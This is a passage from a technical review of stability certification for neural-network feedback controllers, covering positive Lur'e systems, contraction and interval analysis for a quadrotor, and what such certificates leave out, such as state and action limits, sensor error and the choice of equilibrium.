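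The noise in that test was tiny, with a bound that allows a total deviation of about 0.0007 radians or radians per second over the three steps. A real pendulum is not linear, and replacing sin θ by θ at an angle of 0.2 radians causes an error of about 0.0005 in a single step. The theorem also uses exactly n + m steps, so a longer recording cannot average out the noise. The noise model applies only to the recording, and the certified loop runs without disturbances.

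### Plants whose states stay nonnegative

Some plants, called positive systems, have states that cannot become negative, such as concentrations or population sizes. Aizerman's conjecture holds for a class of these systems, though it is false in general, so for that class it is enough to check linear gains, which takes much less computation.

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur’e System with Neural Network Feedback*, state the result for

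dx/dt = Ax + BΦ(Cx),

where B and C have no negative entries. The feedback Φ, here the whole network, must satisfy Σ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ Σ₂y for every nonnegative y. The loop is stable under two conditions:

1. The matrix A + BΣ₁C has no negative entries off its diagonal. This keeps the states nonnegative, because the feedback never pushes a state at zero below zero.
2. All eigenvalues of A + BΣ₂C have negative real parts.

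An example from Montazeri and Siami can be checked by hand. The plant has three states, each entry of its matrix lies in an interval, and the network's gain lies between −3 and −2.44. With the largest plant entries and the weakest feedback, the second matrix has rows

(−6.44, 3.56, 2.56), (4.56, −8.44, 3.56) and (2.56, 3.56, −6.44).

Every row sums to −0.32, and negative row sums prove that condition 2 holds for a matrix with nonnegative off-diagonal entries. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also give a formula for the largest perturbation of A that the loop tolerates. In this example, the loop tolerates any perturbation whose absolute values in each row sum to less than 0.32, as long as the perturbed plant remains positive.

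The network's sector holds only while the sum of the three states is at most 4.5, and Montazeri and Siami leave out the analysis of the certified region. From the state (4.5, 0, 0), some plants in the class make the sum rise at first, so the sector no longer holds. But the cube where every state is between 0 and 1.5 is safe, because the negative row sum forces any state that reaches 1.5 to decrease.

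The same approach covers delays of any length if the feedback never exceeds the delayed coupling it offsets. In a comparison with delays, the positivity test took about 0.00005 seconds for each of two configurations. An IQC test certified only one of them, in 2.22 seconds. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the printed IQC for the delay requires |r|² ≥ 0, where r is the error in the delayed signal. Every signal satisfies this, and with that sign the matrix inequality has no solution. The useful constraint is −|r|² ≥ 0, which the code presumably contained.

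The required structure rules out many familiar plants. For example, no policy can satisfy both conditions for an upright pendulum with angle and angular speed as states, because condition 1 prevents the feedback from exceeding gravity's pull, while condition 2 requires the feedback to exceed it.

### Contraction and interval analysis

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, from March 2026, works with the nonlinear plant without using sectors. It proves contraction, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other at a fixed exponential rate. A second network, trained together with the policy, defines how to measure distance at each state.

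At a single state, contraction is a matrix inequality in the derivatives of the closed loop. To prove it for a whole box of states, the method bounds each entry of the matrix over the box, and must then show that every matrix within these bounds satisfies the inequality. With ten state variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of extreme entries, but a theorem by Rohn shows that checking 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them is enough.

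How the matrix is written affects the bounds, because they treat each occurrence of a variable as independent. The paper gives a one-dimensional example in which an expression that must not exceed zero is written in two algebraically equal forms. Interval arithmetic bounds the first form between −5.75 and 1.5 and the second between −5 and 0, so only the second bound shows that the condition holds.

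The test plant was a ten-state quadrotor, and the policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training took 644 seconds, including 62 seconds of compilation. The certified box covers 10 metres in each direction, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. The controller adds one correction from the policy to a planned action, which lets it follow any feasible trajectory that stays far enough inside the box, whereas a Lyapunov certificate for a single equilibrium does not cover such tracking.

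But the box is not a region of attraction. The proof applies only while the trajectories, and the shortest paths between them, stay inside it, and the paper leaves guaranteeing this to future work. For hovering at the centre of the box, the paper's simplest bound on safe starting states covers only those within about 0.06 of the target state, in mixed units of metres, metres per second and radians. The bound is this small because the nearest limit of the box is a tilt of 0.39 radians and the distance measure may stretch lengths by up to √50. In simulations, much larger deviations also died out, even when trajectories left the box.

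Quadratic constraints give an ellipsoid that the state provably never leaves, and they extend easily to uncertain plants. They become less accurate when the plant is strongly nonlinear, because each nonlinearity needs its own sector. The contraction method handles such a plant directly, but the quadrotor certificate assumes an exact model. Each additional state also doubles the number of corners.

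### What a stability certificate leaves out

A trajectory can converge and still violate safety limits on the state or the action along the way. With quadratic constraints, a state limit such as |x₁| ≤ 0.5 needs only one more matrix inequality, of the same kind that keeps the neurons' inputs in their intervals. For action limits, Zhang and colleagues write the clipping of the action exactly as two ReLU operations and treat them as extra layers of the network. The contraction method does not yet enforce action limits.

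The proofs also assume that the policy receives the true state, or an exact measurement of it. If the sensor in the one-neuron loop reads 0.5 too high, the action becomes −0.8 tanh(x + 0.5). The loop still settles, but at x = −0.67 instead of zero, which is a larger error than the sensor's own. The analysis can include a known bound on the sensor error as another constraint. A trustworthy bound is harder to find for a camera and an image-recognition network, whose mistakes may depend on lighting or unexpected objects.

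Finally, the engineer chooses the equilibrium, and the test does not evaluate that choice. Wang and colleagues point out that a network's biases can shift the equilibrium or remove it. A stable equilibrium can also be useless. In the dissipativity experiments described earlier, for example, the unconstrained networks learned to let the pendulum fall. With friction, a pendulum hanging straight down under zero torque is asymptotically stable, so a test at that equilibrium would certify the policy.

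Comparing the loop with one that engineers already trust can reveal such a failure. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) start a neural loop and a reference loop from the same state and use IQCs to bound the difference between their outputs. They apply this to a robot arm and a model of the Apollo lander. Their main measure divides the size of the difference by √(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²), where y and ŷ are the two outputs. This ratio is zero when the outputs agree and cannot exceed √2, so only a bound well below √2 is informative.
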